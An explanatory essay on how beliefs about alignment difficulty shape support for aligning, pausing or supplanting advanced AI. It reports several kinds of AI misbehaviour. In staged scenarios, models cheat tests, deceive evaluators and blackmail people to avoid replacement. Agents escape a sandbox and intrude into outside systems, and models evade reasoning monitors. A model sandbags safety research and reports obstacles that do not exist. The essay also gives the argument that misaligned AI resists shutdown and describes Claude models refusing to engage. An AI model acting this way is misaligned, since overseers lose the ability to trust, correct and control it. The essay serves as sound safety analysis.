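# Which beliefs decide whether researchers want to align, stop or supplant advanced AI

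## What do "align", "stop" and "supplant" mean, and what is a crux?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It does not exist yet, but several companies are working towards it. Many researchers, and some of the people who run those companies, fear that it could lead to catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, but they disagree about what to do. Some want to align it, which means making AI safe while continuing to develop it. Others want to stop it by preventing anyone from building it, either temporarily or permanently. A smaller group wants to supplant it by reaching greater intelligence another way, through enhanced human brains or whole brain emulation. Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does.

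Researchers who want to "supplant" advanced AI want to replace machine superintelligence. Wanting AI to replace humanity is a different view, called successionism, which the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sets aside as a minority position in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*. Anthony Aguirre (2025) uses the word in the opposite sense in *Keep the Future Human*, where he warns that AI could be a species that "supplants us".

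Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or humanity, intend, and those intentions can differ. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), separates goal alignment, which is whether the AI tries to do the task it has, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to general principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is new. An AI with only goal alignment could very effectively serve someone with terrible aims. Pachocki has value alignment in mind when he talks about the long term.

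There are also degrees of stopping. A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, with no fixed end date. A pause is a halt that its backers intend to be temporary. A slowdown is neither, because capabilities keep rising.

### Four approaches as lists of steps

A strategy needs to specify the order of its steps. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has written out four approaches almost as algorithms. Several of them aim for an "AI defence system", meaning a way to disable other people's unaligned AI or prevent them from creating it.

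The conservative approach, which Kosoy favours, puts theory before capability:

1. Stop as much AI capability work outside this process as possible.
2. Develop the mathematics of intelligent agents until it supports alignment methods that deserve high confidence.
3. Test the theory in ways that do little harm if it is wrong.
4. If a test fails, go back to the theory. If it succeeds, try something more ambitious, until an AI defence system is ready.

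The incrementalist approach reverses the order, and Kosoy identifies it with the plans of the more safety-conscious people at the leading labs:

1. Find an advance in AI capability by any means, trial and error included.
2. Find a way to align the new design.
3. Check the result with experiments and with tools for inspecting the model's internals. If it fails, go back to step 2.
4. Deploy an AI defence system if current capabilities allow one, then return to step 1.

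The Butlerian approach (after the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*) has a single step, which is to postpone transformative AI indefinitely. The difficulty is that its backers must then build the defence system without that AI's help. Last comes the transhumanist approach:

1. Stop AI work, or at least anything that could advance capabilities.
2. Create technology that substantially raises human intelligence.
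3. Leave the rest of the problem to the people it produces.

The incrementalist approach is to align AI, and the Butlerian approach is the purest form of stopping. Kosoy's conservative plan is to stop first and align afterwards, while the transhumanist plan is to stop, supplant, and hand on whatever remains. So three of the four begin with some kind of stop, and Kosoy places most approaches on a continuum with the Butlerian one at the far end.

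Kosoy's lists describe things people could do, whereas Häggström describes three main ways humanity might survive. A technical obstacle might stall AI progress before the systems can overpower anyone. Alignment might turn out much easier than expected, or even happen by default. Or people might impose an effective moratorium, lasting indefinitely or until someone can guarantee that it is safe to continue.

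Nobody can adopt the technical obstacle as a strategy, because it depends on luck. Easy alignment is partly luck too. Häggström allows for mixtures. For example, an obstacle might delay superintelligence until 2070 and give researchers the decades they need to solve a medium-hard alignment problem. But his scheme has no obvious place for a hard problem that the labs solve on schedule by working very hard, which is roughly what the labs hope for. It also leaves out supplanting, which would presumably have to happen during a moratorium.

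### Stages of one plan

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a simple model that shows why the strategies overlap. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Alignment research extends the range, while a halt keeps the frontier from advancing. Enhanced humans, if anyone could produce them, would be better researchers and so extend the range faster than today's humans can. With many developers, each must stay inside its own range, because one company's caution achieves little if another company exceeds its range.

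On this picture a halt is what Carlsmith calls a waystation, a milestone that makes the rest of the route easier, though people still have to plan that route. It therefore matters a great deal what people expect to do with the extra time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, he argues, so an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Kosoy would use the time for mathematics, which depends much less on having the newest model.

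Pachocki's account of the history is closer to Amodei's view: concrete progress on alignment has mostly been intertwined with progress in AI generally. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *The Three Filters*, an essay by an employee of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, uses the same example to argue the opposite. It concedes that the method improved alignment, but argues that it improved capabilities much more and that its successors will do the same. They can both be right about the history and still disagree about whether the gain in safety was worth the faster progress in capabilities.

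Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to stop first and attempt alignment later. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the case for a shutdown to a general audience. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft international agreement restates the premise that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. The agreement opposes the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which leaves room for a later attempt. Carlsmith describes the leadership's plan as a global pause, after which cognitively enhanced humans would work on alignment, and quotes a 2024 update in which MIRI reported that both men opposed attempting technical alignment at humanity's "current level of cognitive ability". *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, however, presents enhancement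 as the most promising of several paths after a shutdown and recommends exploring the others too.

In that plan, supplanting is an interim step, and aligned machine superintelligence can still arrive at the end. Another option is to supplant it permanently. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* proposes germline engineering, which alters genes that children inherit, as "an alternative vision to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that matches humans across the board). The commenter frames the choice as making one alien supergenius or many human geniuses.

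Carlsmith calls it "victory" when humanity keeps control and also gets the main benefits of superintelligence, and "costly non-failure" when it keeps control but gives up some of those benefits. Supplanting AI permanently probably means costly non-failure if it relies on biology, because no one can copy a biological brain or run it at a thousand times its normal speed. Emulations can be copied and sped up, but Carlsmith counts an emulation as enhanced human labour only if it preserves the person's motivations, and otherwise as just another AI.

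*HIA and X-risk part 1* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2025) gives a short argument for enhancement that applies to any version of it. (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is existential risk.) It argues that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one for avoiding catastrophe, so raising it would probably help. This applies the "reversal test", which asks anyone who opposes a change in one direction whether they would welcome a change in the other. The first premise is the weak point, since less intelligent people would presumably also be slower to build dangerous AI. Kosoy doubts that enhancement would come in time or leave people's values intact.

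### Who wants what

The leading labs belong with the aligners, though in September 2026 they moved towards supporting a slowdown. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Ben Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Rishabh Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, collected the replies: Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saw the "right path forward", and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". Roger Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that these companies rarely agree on anything so important, and that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

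Pacing is different from stopping. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". OpenAI's position is similar. Pachocki wants both stronger alignment work and a coordinated slowdown, and believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His colleague Chris Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Meanwhile, OpenAI is still building automated researchers that would work on both alignment and capabilities.

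Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, draws his line by type of system. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants nobody to build a system that has all three at or above the top human level. "Tool AI" is what remains. A tool can be extremely capable, even superhuman at its task, so long as it lacks the full combination and people can control it to a degree that matches its power. To hold the line he proposes:

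- accounting for the computing power that goes into training and running AI, with hard caps on both
- strict legal liability for harm from systems that combine the three properties, and protection from that liability for developers of more limited ones
- regulation in tiers, with safety guarantees before anyone develops the most dangerous systems

Humanity might later choose to build something more "sovereign", in his word, but only as a deliberate collective decision and once the science and institutions are ready. He is therefore a stopper on superintelligence, though he supports building nearly everything else.

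The table summarises each position in one line. The ControlAI row is based on the views of one employee, who says these views "mostly overlap" with the organisation's.

| Who | Strategy | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading labs | Align, at a slower pace | Keep building, and give safety work time to keep up | Amodei; Pachocki; Sharma |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Stop, then align | Hold back capability work until a mathematical theory supports safe designs | Kosoy's description of the conservative approach |
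| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Stop, supplant for a time, then align | Shut AI development down, enhance humans, let them solve alignment | Carlsmith; *Why would making humans smarter help?* |
| ControlAI | Stop or slow | Coordinate globally first; any later building happens under all parties' supervision | *The Three Filters* |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Supplant | Amplify human intelligence, because that probably lowers existential risk | Benson-Tilsen |
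| Anthony Aguirre | Stop AGI and superintelligence | Build tool AI instead | Aguirre |

### What makes a belief a crux

A belief is a crux for someone if reversing it, while holding their other beliefs fixed, would change which strategy they favour. The same belief can therefore be a crux for one person and not for another. Forecasting researchers have quantified the idea, but this simple definition is enough to sort most arguments.

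Amodei gives an unusually clear example of a crux. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. To the last reason he adds, in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". By his own account, then, his belief that AI can be built safely passes the counterfactual test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, identifies much the same crux. He thinks Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if competent operation plus moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and he complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. A promise to change course is weaker evidence than a change of course, but it shows that anyone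 trying to persuade Amodei to stop would have to dispute whether AI can be built safely.

Häggström argues that people who oppose a moratorium are implicitly betting on a technical obstacle or on easy alignment. He treats this as the crux for everybody, calling it "the core of our disagreement". The only other opponents he mentions are those who think a moratorium is literally impossible, whom he dismisses in a footnote as fatalists. That dismissal seems too quick. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard and a halt even harder has a coherent reason to work on alignment, and their crux is whether a halt can work.

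The difficulty of alignment can also be a matter of heated disagreement without being a crux, as in *The Three Filters*. *The Three Filters* argues with some force that alignment is probably very hard, but it also insists that easy alignment would not save the world. A race to superintelligence would still threaten all-out war between nuclear powers, and the winner could still set up a permanent dictatorship. Persuading the author that alignment is easy would therefore not change the author's strategy.

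This is because any one of the three dangers would be enough to support the position. Ruling out one would leave the other two, so none is a crux by itself. But the essay traces all three to the competitive pressure on companies and states to develop advanced AI first. If its author has a crux, it is probably the belief that only global coordination can remove that pressure.

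## How hard is it to align a superintelligence?

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it is not possible to build AI safely. MIRI's researchers already think that present methods cannot do it. In MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Much of the distance between Amodei and MIRI comes from how hard they think alignment is, and that depends on three questions:

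- Do training methods give an AI the goals its developers intend?
- Do methods that work on weaker systems carry over to systems that could overpower humanity?
- Would a failure show while people can still correct it?

A good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another. If developers always caught failures in time, they could live with unreliable training, because they could retrain whatever went wrong. Nobody would need to catch failures if training gave an AI the right goals at every level of capability. A thorough pessimist therefore has to expect bad answers to all three questions. Pessimists think the bad answers occur together, so they don't accept that needing all three weakens their case, as it would if the answers were independent.

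### Why the pessimists expect failure

Yudkowsky, who wrote out the argument at length in 2022, sets the bar for success very low. He doesn't ask for an AI that shares human values exactly, or for a proof of safety. He would settle for an AI that can carry out one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks the field is not on course to manage even that. He and Soares repeat the argument in their 2025 book. In outline:

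1. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well, and nobody can then read the system's goals off those numbers.
2. Many different goals would produce good scores in training. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and the result was creatures that like sugar and fat. Those tastes went with eating well until people invented junk food.
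3. A capable AI with the wrong goal has reason to resist correction, because it will achieve less of almost any goal if people change it or switch it off.
4. Developers can train an AI only where failure is survivable. Its good behaviour then has to extend to situations in which it really could overpower people.
5. Some problems don't appear until an AI is dangerous, so developers can fix everything they see in weaker systems and still miss them.
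6. Once an AI is that dangerous, an alignment failure kills the people who would have learned from it.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having no second attempt. His "first critical try" is the first time an AI operates at a level where it could kill everyone if it were unaligned. Researchers can learn as much as they like from weaker systems before then, but they can't learn from a failure on that try.

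Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. He says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He thinks alignment is so hard because people have to solve it quickly and without retries. A halt would give them more time but still no retries, and he thinks either constraint alone would be a grave threat to humanity.

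Yudkowsky's example of an alignment problem that appears late is an AI that behaves well in order to fool its developers, which it can do only once it is fairly capable. If this kind of deception comes about midway through the order in which alignment problems appear, around half of them will turn up only after AIs have started to deceive the people looking for them. He picks the midpoint because he lacks better information, so the half is only an illustration.

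The comparison with evolution is easier to attack, because AI developers can choose the training data, examine the result and try again, while evolution had no designer to do this. MIRI accepts that modern training is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple solutions first and build on them, and that this is how humans ended up with stand-ins for the "real" target. MIRI also separates choosing the right goal (outer alignment) from getting any chosen goal into the system (inner alignment). It considers inner alignment the more basic problem, since a well-chosen goal is of little use if developers cannot install it.

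### The incremental reply

The leading labs mostly reject the idea that superintelligence will arrive in a single leap. On the incrementalist approach, each model helps developers build and check its successor. If each step is small, alignment methods only have to extend a little at a time, and the last model before the critical one will closely resemble it.

Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic, makes this case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025 Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo. Several companies were scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a reward for success), and the resulting models cheated on coding tests and deceived evaluators. In staged scenarios, most of them would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. By November, Anthropic's newest model behaved much better, and OpenAI's and Google's had also improved. Simple fixes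 produced much of the improvement. For example, Anthropic added some training data aimed at the kind of misconduct seen in the staged scenarios, and the rate of that misconduct fell to essentially zero.

These comparisons rely on automated auditing. One AI is given a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving. Another AI then grades the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. One worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic found a dataset that was making one model more likely to recognise tests and removed it. The model became less aware of tests and also less misaligned. If awareness explained most of its good behaviour, one would expect it to have become more misaligned.

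So there is evidence that developers can correct the faults they find in current models. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Boaz Barak (2026) also wrote that alignment was improving as models became more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Leike admits that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. He says that aligning a system whose actions nobody understands is an unsolved problem. The hope is that people only need to align an AI that does research about as well as they do, which could then take on the harder work.

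An AI's behaviour may change suddenly even if its capability rises smoothly. Kosoy imagines AIs that cooperate because they know people have power over them. People gradually hand over the economy to them, and one day the AIs no longer need to cooperate. But this would come without warning only if every earlier AI judged its own strength correctly. A less careful one would presumably turn against people too early and fail. Its developers would learn something from this, but it is less clear what, since retraining might remove the motive or only make the next attempt less clumsy.

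Kosoy also doubts that capability will rise smoothly. A new design could make existing alignment methods irrelevant, leaving developers with a powerful system and no tested way to align it.

### What researchers have not met yet

Evan Hubinger's view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) falls between Leike's and MIRI's. Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, and thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale, which compares alignment, in order of increasing difficulty, to building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP, an open problem in theoretical computer science. Alignment is at the steam engine level if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is still quite possible, and that researchers have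 seen little evidence against it.

Hubinger argues that researchers have met only easy versions of the problem. People can still check what models do by reading transcripts, so researchers haven't yet had to oversee anything smarter than themselves. They have seen models behave well for the wrong reasons, but always in ways that were easy to expose. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated how likely each of three causes of misalignment was to be catastrophic, and he revisited them in November 2025.

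| Cause of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona, or character | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Heavy reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks creates an agent with goals of its own | 20–25% | Developers have hardly done this yet, and it remains the most worrying |

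Misaligned personas could become harder to spot as models improve. If a weak model tries to act as it imagines a malign superintelligence would, it will do so badly, and training will favour some other persona. A stronger model could do it well. The misaligned personas seen in today's tests are crude and seem to come straight from fiction, so they may be a poor guide to those of later models.

Companies would pay a great deal for an AI that could run a business, and training for such a long task rewards gathering money and influence. The worry is that enough of this training might produce an agent that pursues its own goals over years. Such an agent would have reason to behave well during training to keep those goals. Its behaviour would then already earn the highest reward, so further training would not push its goals to change.

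A commenter under the essay disagreed that researchers had learned so little. The commenter pointed out that the older pessimistic theory had not predicted that today's systems would resemble people, or crowds of people, more than ruthless optimisers. That seems a fair point against a figure like 90%, but it does little to counter Hubinger's view, since he expects the human-like personas to give way only after much more training on long tasks.

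One of Hubinger's reasons for reassurance has already weakened. He found misaligned models easy to catch partly because they wrote their plans in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish that reasoning directly, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But Pachocki now reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. Their reasoning also increasingly overlaps with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise.

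### Can anyone measure alignment?

Kosoy's objection to the incremental plan is that nobody knows how to confirm that a new model is aligned. Companies could count a model as aligned when it behaves well enough to sell, but an AI that is only biding its time would pass that test. Even without deliberate deception, developers might select a model that behaves well whenever they check it but reasons quite differently from how they suppose. Kosoy thinks that to complete even one round of the plan, developers first need tools that can detect any unintended motive inside the system. They would also need a way to know that those tools worked.

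The best answer to that last point is probably model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw to see whether their methods can find it. The name compares them to fruit flies and other species that are easy to study, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains. In one experiment that Hubinger describes, researchers trained a model on invented documents about an AI that flatters the system grading it. They then trained it directly on some of the traits in the documents, and it picked up the others too. Because researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can measure how accurately a tool detects it.

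This is a real test, but it covers only flaws that somebody thought to plant. A motive that developed on its own during long training might be harder to find. A second difficulty came up when Barak discussed the subject with critics. He granted that tests miss things but argued that the gap between observed and actual alignment has limits. One critic replied that labs keep training away whatever misconduct they can see, so a model will eventually look aligned whether or not it is.

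Kosoy's standard still seems too strict for today's models. A rough measure is good enough when mistakes are recoverable, and developers can learn from the mistakes it misses. The standard becomes reasonable as systems approach the point where a single mistake could be irreversible, and no existing tool comes close to meeting it.

Measures of alignment can already conflict. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both claims can be true, because the model may have improved in most respects and got worse in one. Whether it is better aligned overall then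 depends on how much weight each kind of misconduct gets.

### The evidence from 2026

In late September OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* states that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

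This supports the incremental case in one important way, because the tests caught the problem and the company gave up a launch as a result. But it also shows that alignment doesn't automatically improve with each version, which Leike's 2025 comparisons might have led one to hope. Mint adds that GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI faced a choice between persistence and staying within bounds. This fits the pessimists' account rather well, since MIRI has long argued that the drive that makes an AI useful on long tasks also makes it push past people who get in its way. However, one model is weak evidence for such a general claim, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

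Failures outside the laboratory are more troubling. In July, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 took part in the intrusion, according to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*. OpenAI did not find out for a week, Fortune (2026) reported. Another OpenAI model got into an Australian health database.

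Pachocki notes that the agents in the July case never tried to manipulate people, although they ignored other limits they had learned in training in other settings. This is direct evidence that values can carry over only partly to new situations.

Detection seems to have improved since then. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the July incident and held back certain larger runs for longer. In its account of Astra's development, OpenAI says it strengthened monitoring and alignment training before it restarted a large run on 28 August. Mint reports that when another model got round its restrictions on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A drop in detection time from a week to 15 minutes is the kind of improvement expected under the incremental plan, but two incidents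 are too few to show a trend. Two and a half hours might also be a long time with a much more capable system.

Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that since July Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed that their models took forbidden actions during testing, so far without significant consequences. The companies could recover from these failures and learn from them, so none was a critical try. The cases are strong evidence that training does not reliably instil the intended limits, but much weaker evidence about whether developers would notice a superintelligence going wrong, because these models were not very good at hiding what they did.

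Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, was supposed to help with that. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team was moving away from its long-term attempt to explain models completely. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into readable text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

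The change is partly because models increasingly think without writing anything down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn to practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues. Now that two leading teams have stepped back from seeking full understanding, probably nobody will be able to read a model's goals directly any time soon. That makes early detection less likely, though the new monitors may partly make up for this.

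A result from October makes the outlook less bleak. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that individual neurons in an open model each have one main function, which accounts for about 90% of what they do, a far larger share than most researchers had believed. Some people at OpenAI hailed this as a historic breakthrough. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the result important but doesn't think it shows that interpretability is nearly solved, let alone alignment. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still have to find out what the whole system is trying to achieve.

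In November Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Speaking only for himself in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) traces the danger to what training rewards. Developers want helpful behaviour but can reward only behaviour that scores well, so they get models that pursue high scores, and some of these models cheat. When developers penalise the cheating they can detect, a model may stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat without being detected. Christiano says both happen and that no available fix is dependable yet.

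The training instils the wrong goal, correction may hide that goal, and a more capable model will hide it better. Christiano thinks the July intrusion followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents lacked the ambition to take over completely and had not come to see people as obstacles to overcome.

His probabilities are far below MIRI's. He would put the chance of takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and he hopes more caution will make it much lower. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He did not derive these numbers from a model, and he calls any such figure subjective. His reasoning matters more than the numbers. He sees much more scope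 than MIRI does for effort and caution to change the outcome.

### What each level of difficulty implies

If alignment is a steam engine problem, the natural strategy is to align, because trial and error would be enough and a long halt would delay the benefits of AI for little extra safety. Developers could still fail through carelessness, as Hubinger warns. In 2026, models kept breaking limits that their developers had tried to teach them, which makes it harder to believe that alignment is this easy. It still could be, since the developers found these failures and could work on them.

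If aligning a superintelligence is more like the Apollo programme, today's researchers can solve it but may need more time than a race allows, which favours a pause. Christiano's position is close to this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises it as a call to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Christiano fears that current ways of assessing risk would not reveal in time that things were going wrong.

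Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed training its next model from November to January and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Whether that is anywhere near enough depends on the same belief about how hard alignment is, a point Mowshowitz makes about the company as a whole in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

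Researchers' views on how hard alignment is do not fully determine which strategy they support. A researcher who expects catastrophe may still oppose a government halt because they think officials would make matters worse, and one who thinks the risk is moderate may support a halt because it would end the race.

Finally, alignment might be too hard for present researchers, however long they have. A pause would then only postpone the failure, unless something changed during it. The researchers themselves could change, which is the argument for supplanting AI with enhanced humans, who might be able to solve the problem. If they couldn't solve it either, the only safe course would be never to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky favours enhancement over a permanent ban because he thinks, as in his remark about the textbook, that the answer exists and is probably simple, but that people as they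 are now won't find it in time.

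## Can AI systems do the alignment research?

The better researchers might not have to be human. Leike, for one, hopes to hand the harder work to AI.

If AI systems can do the alignment research, a long halt and human enhancement both become much less appealing. AI researchers would be fast and numerous, so alignment would take fewer years and a long halt would achieve less. They would also already supply the extra intelligence that enhanced humans are meant to provide. If AI systems can't do the research, human researchers will have to keep up with capability research that AI is already speeding up. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, estimates the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. The remaining options would be to slow capability research, find cleverer humans, or both.

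### The case for an "alignment MVP"

Carlsmith makes the fullest argument for automation in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He borrows Leike's idea of an "alignment MVP". An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. An alignment MVP is an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts.

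Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. Humans could do all the research themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP and then do the research with it. An MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could complete the first route, they could also complete the second. Humans might also be able to build an MVP but get no further by themselves, so the second route works in more cases. It is probably faster too. Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by imagining the humans-only route, but now thinks that was the wrong way to judge it.

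This seems right as a claim about what is possible. But people on the second route also have to know that they have built an MVP, and not just something that resembles one. They would be relying on research from systems they don't yet fully trust, a risk the humans-only route avoids. Carlsmith doesn't assume they would stop supervising. Humans could keep checking an MVP's work and step in when they found a problem.

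### Does the AI have to be aligned first?

Using AI to do alignment research looks circular, since the AI's own alignment is in doubt when it starts. Carlsmith replies that the first AIs to do this research need only match human experts, so nobody has to align a superintelligence to get started. He also thinks that building these AIs will mostly take more of the experimental work that people already do. Engineers can build an AI that does physics without first doing much physics themselves, and he expects something similar for alignment research.

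He adds that an AI doing research may not need the traits that would make it dangerous. It could work on short tasks without long-term goals, and an AI running experiments on another model's internals may not need to know much about its own situation. That was a reasonable hope in 2025, but the labs have not built their models that way. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

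### Who checks the research?

Even an AI with no hidden aims could produce bad research that people can't recognise as bad. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In some work there is a number to improve, such as how often a model flatters its user.
- Ordinary science has no single number, but experiments, predictions and mathematics keep it in check.
- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about whether a result is right. Philosophy is like this, and so is much of the work of deciding which dangers from future AI are real.

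People have a good record of evaluating ordinary science but a poor record with conceptual research. Much alignment research is ordinary science, but Carlsmith assumes that the full path to superintelligence will also need a lot of conceptual research.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and then using it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory directly, can reach the same results with the AI's help. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. If a method passed such tests, researchers would have some reason to trust it on questions nobody can answer yet. Carlsmith admits that it is unclear how widely this would work. A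 crowd of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new string theory even if AIs debated it in front of them.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that, even without sabotage, an automated programme could produce convincing research, and a convincing assessment that the next system is safe, with serious errors that both humans and AIs miss. Researchers would then go ahead with false confidence, whereas they could stop if they knew they had no solution. Carlsmith accepts that mistakes are worse in alignment research than in capability research, where developers can usually repeat a failed training run. His plan reduces the danger only if the new checking methods are ready before anyone has to rely on them.

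### Sabotage and withheld effort

A scheming AI, one that hides its aims while it seeks power, could deliberately put flaws into its research. It could also do worse work than it is capable of, which researchers call sandbagging. Science's good record of catching mistakes offers only limited reassurance, because scientists have rarely had to guard against colleagues who wanted the whole project to fail.

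Carlsmith thinks the first AIs able to do alignment research may not scheme, and that developers may be able to detect and prevent scheming if it occurs. As a last resort, developers could use work from scheming AIs if they could check it thoroughly, draw out the AIs' full ability and block their chances to escape or manipulate people. He calls this very dangerous and says that developers on course to do it should first look for another plan, such as holding capabilities back.

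The evidence on sabotage is mixed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although two Claude models often refused to engage. OpenAI's later findings about GPT-6 Astra are more worrying. On safety tasks, OpenAI's researchers saw the model abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, framed as either safety or capability research. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing. In most of the sessions that first raised concern, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

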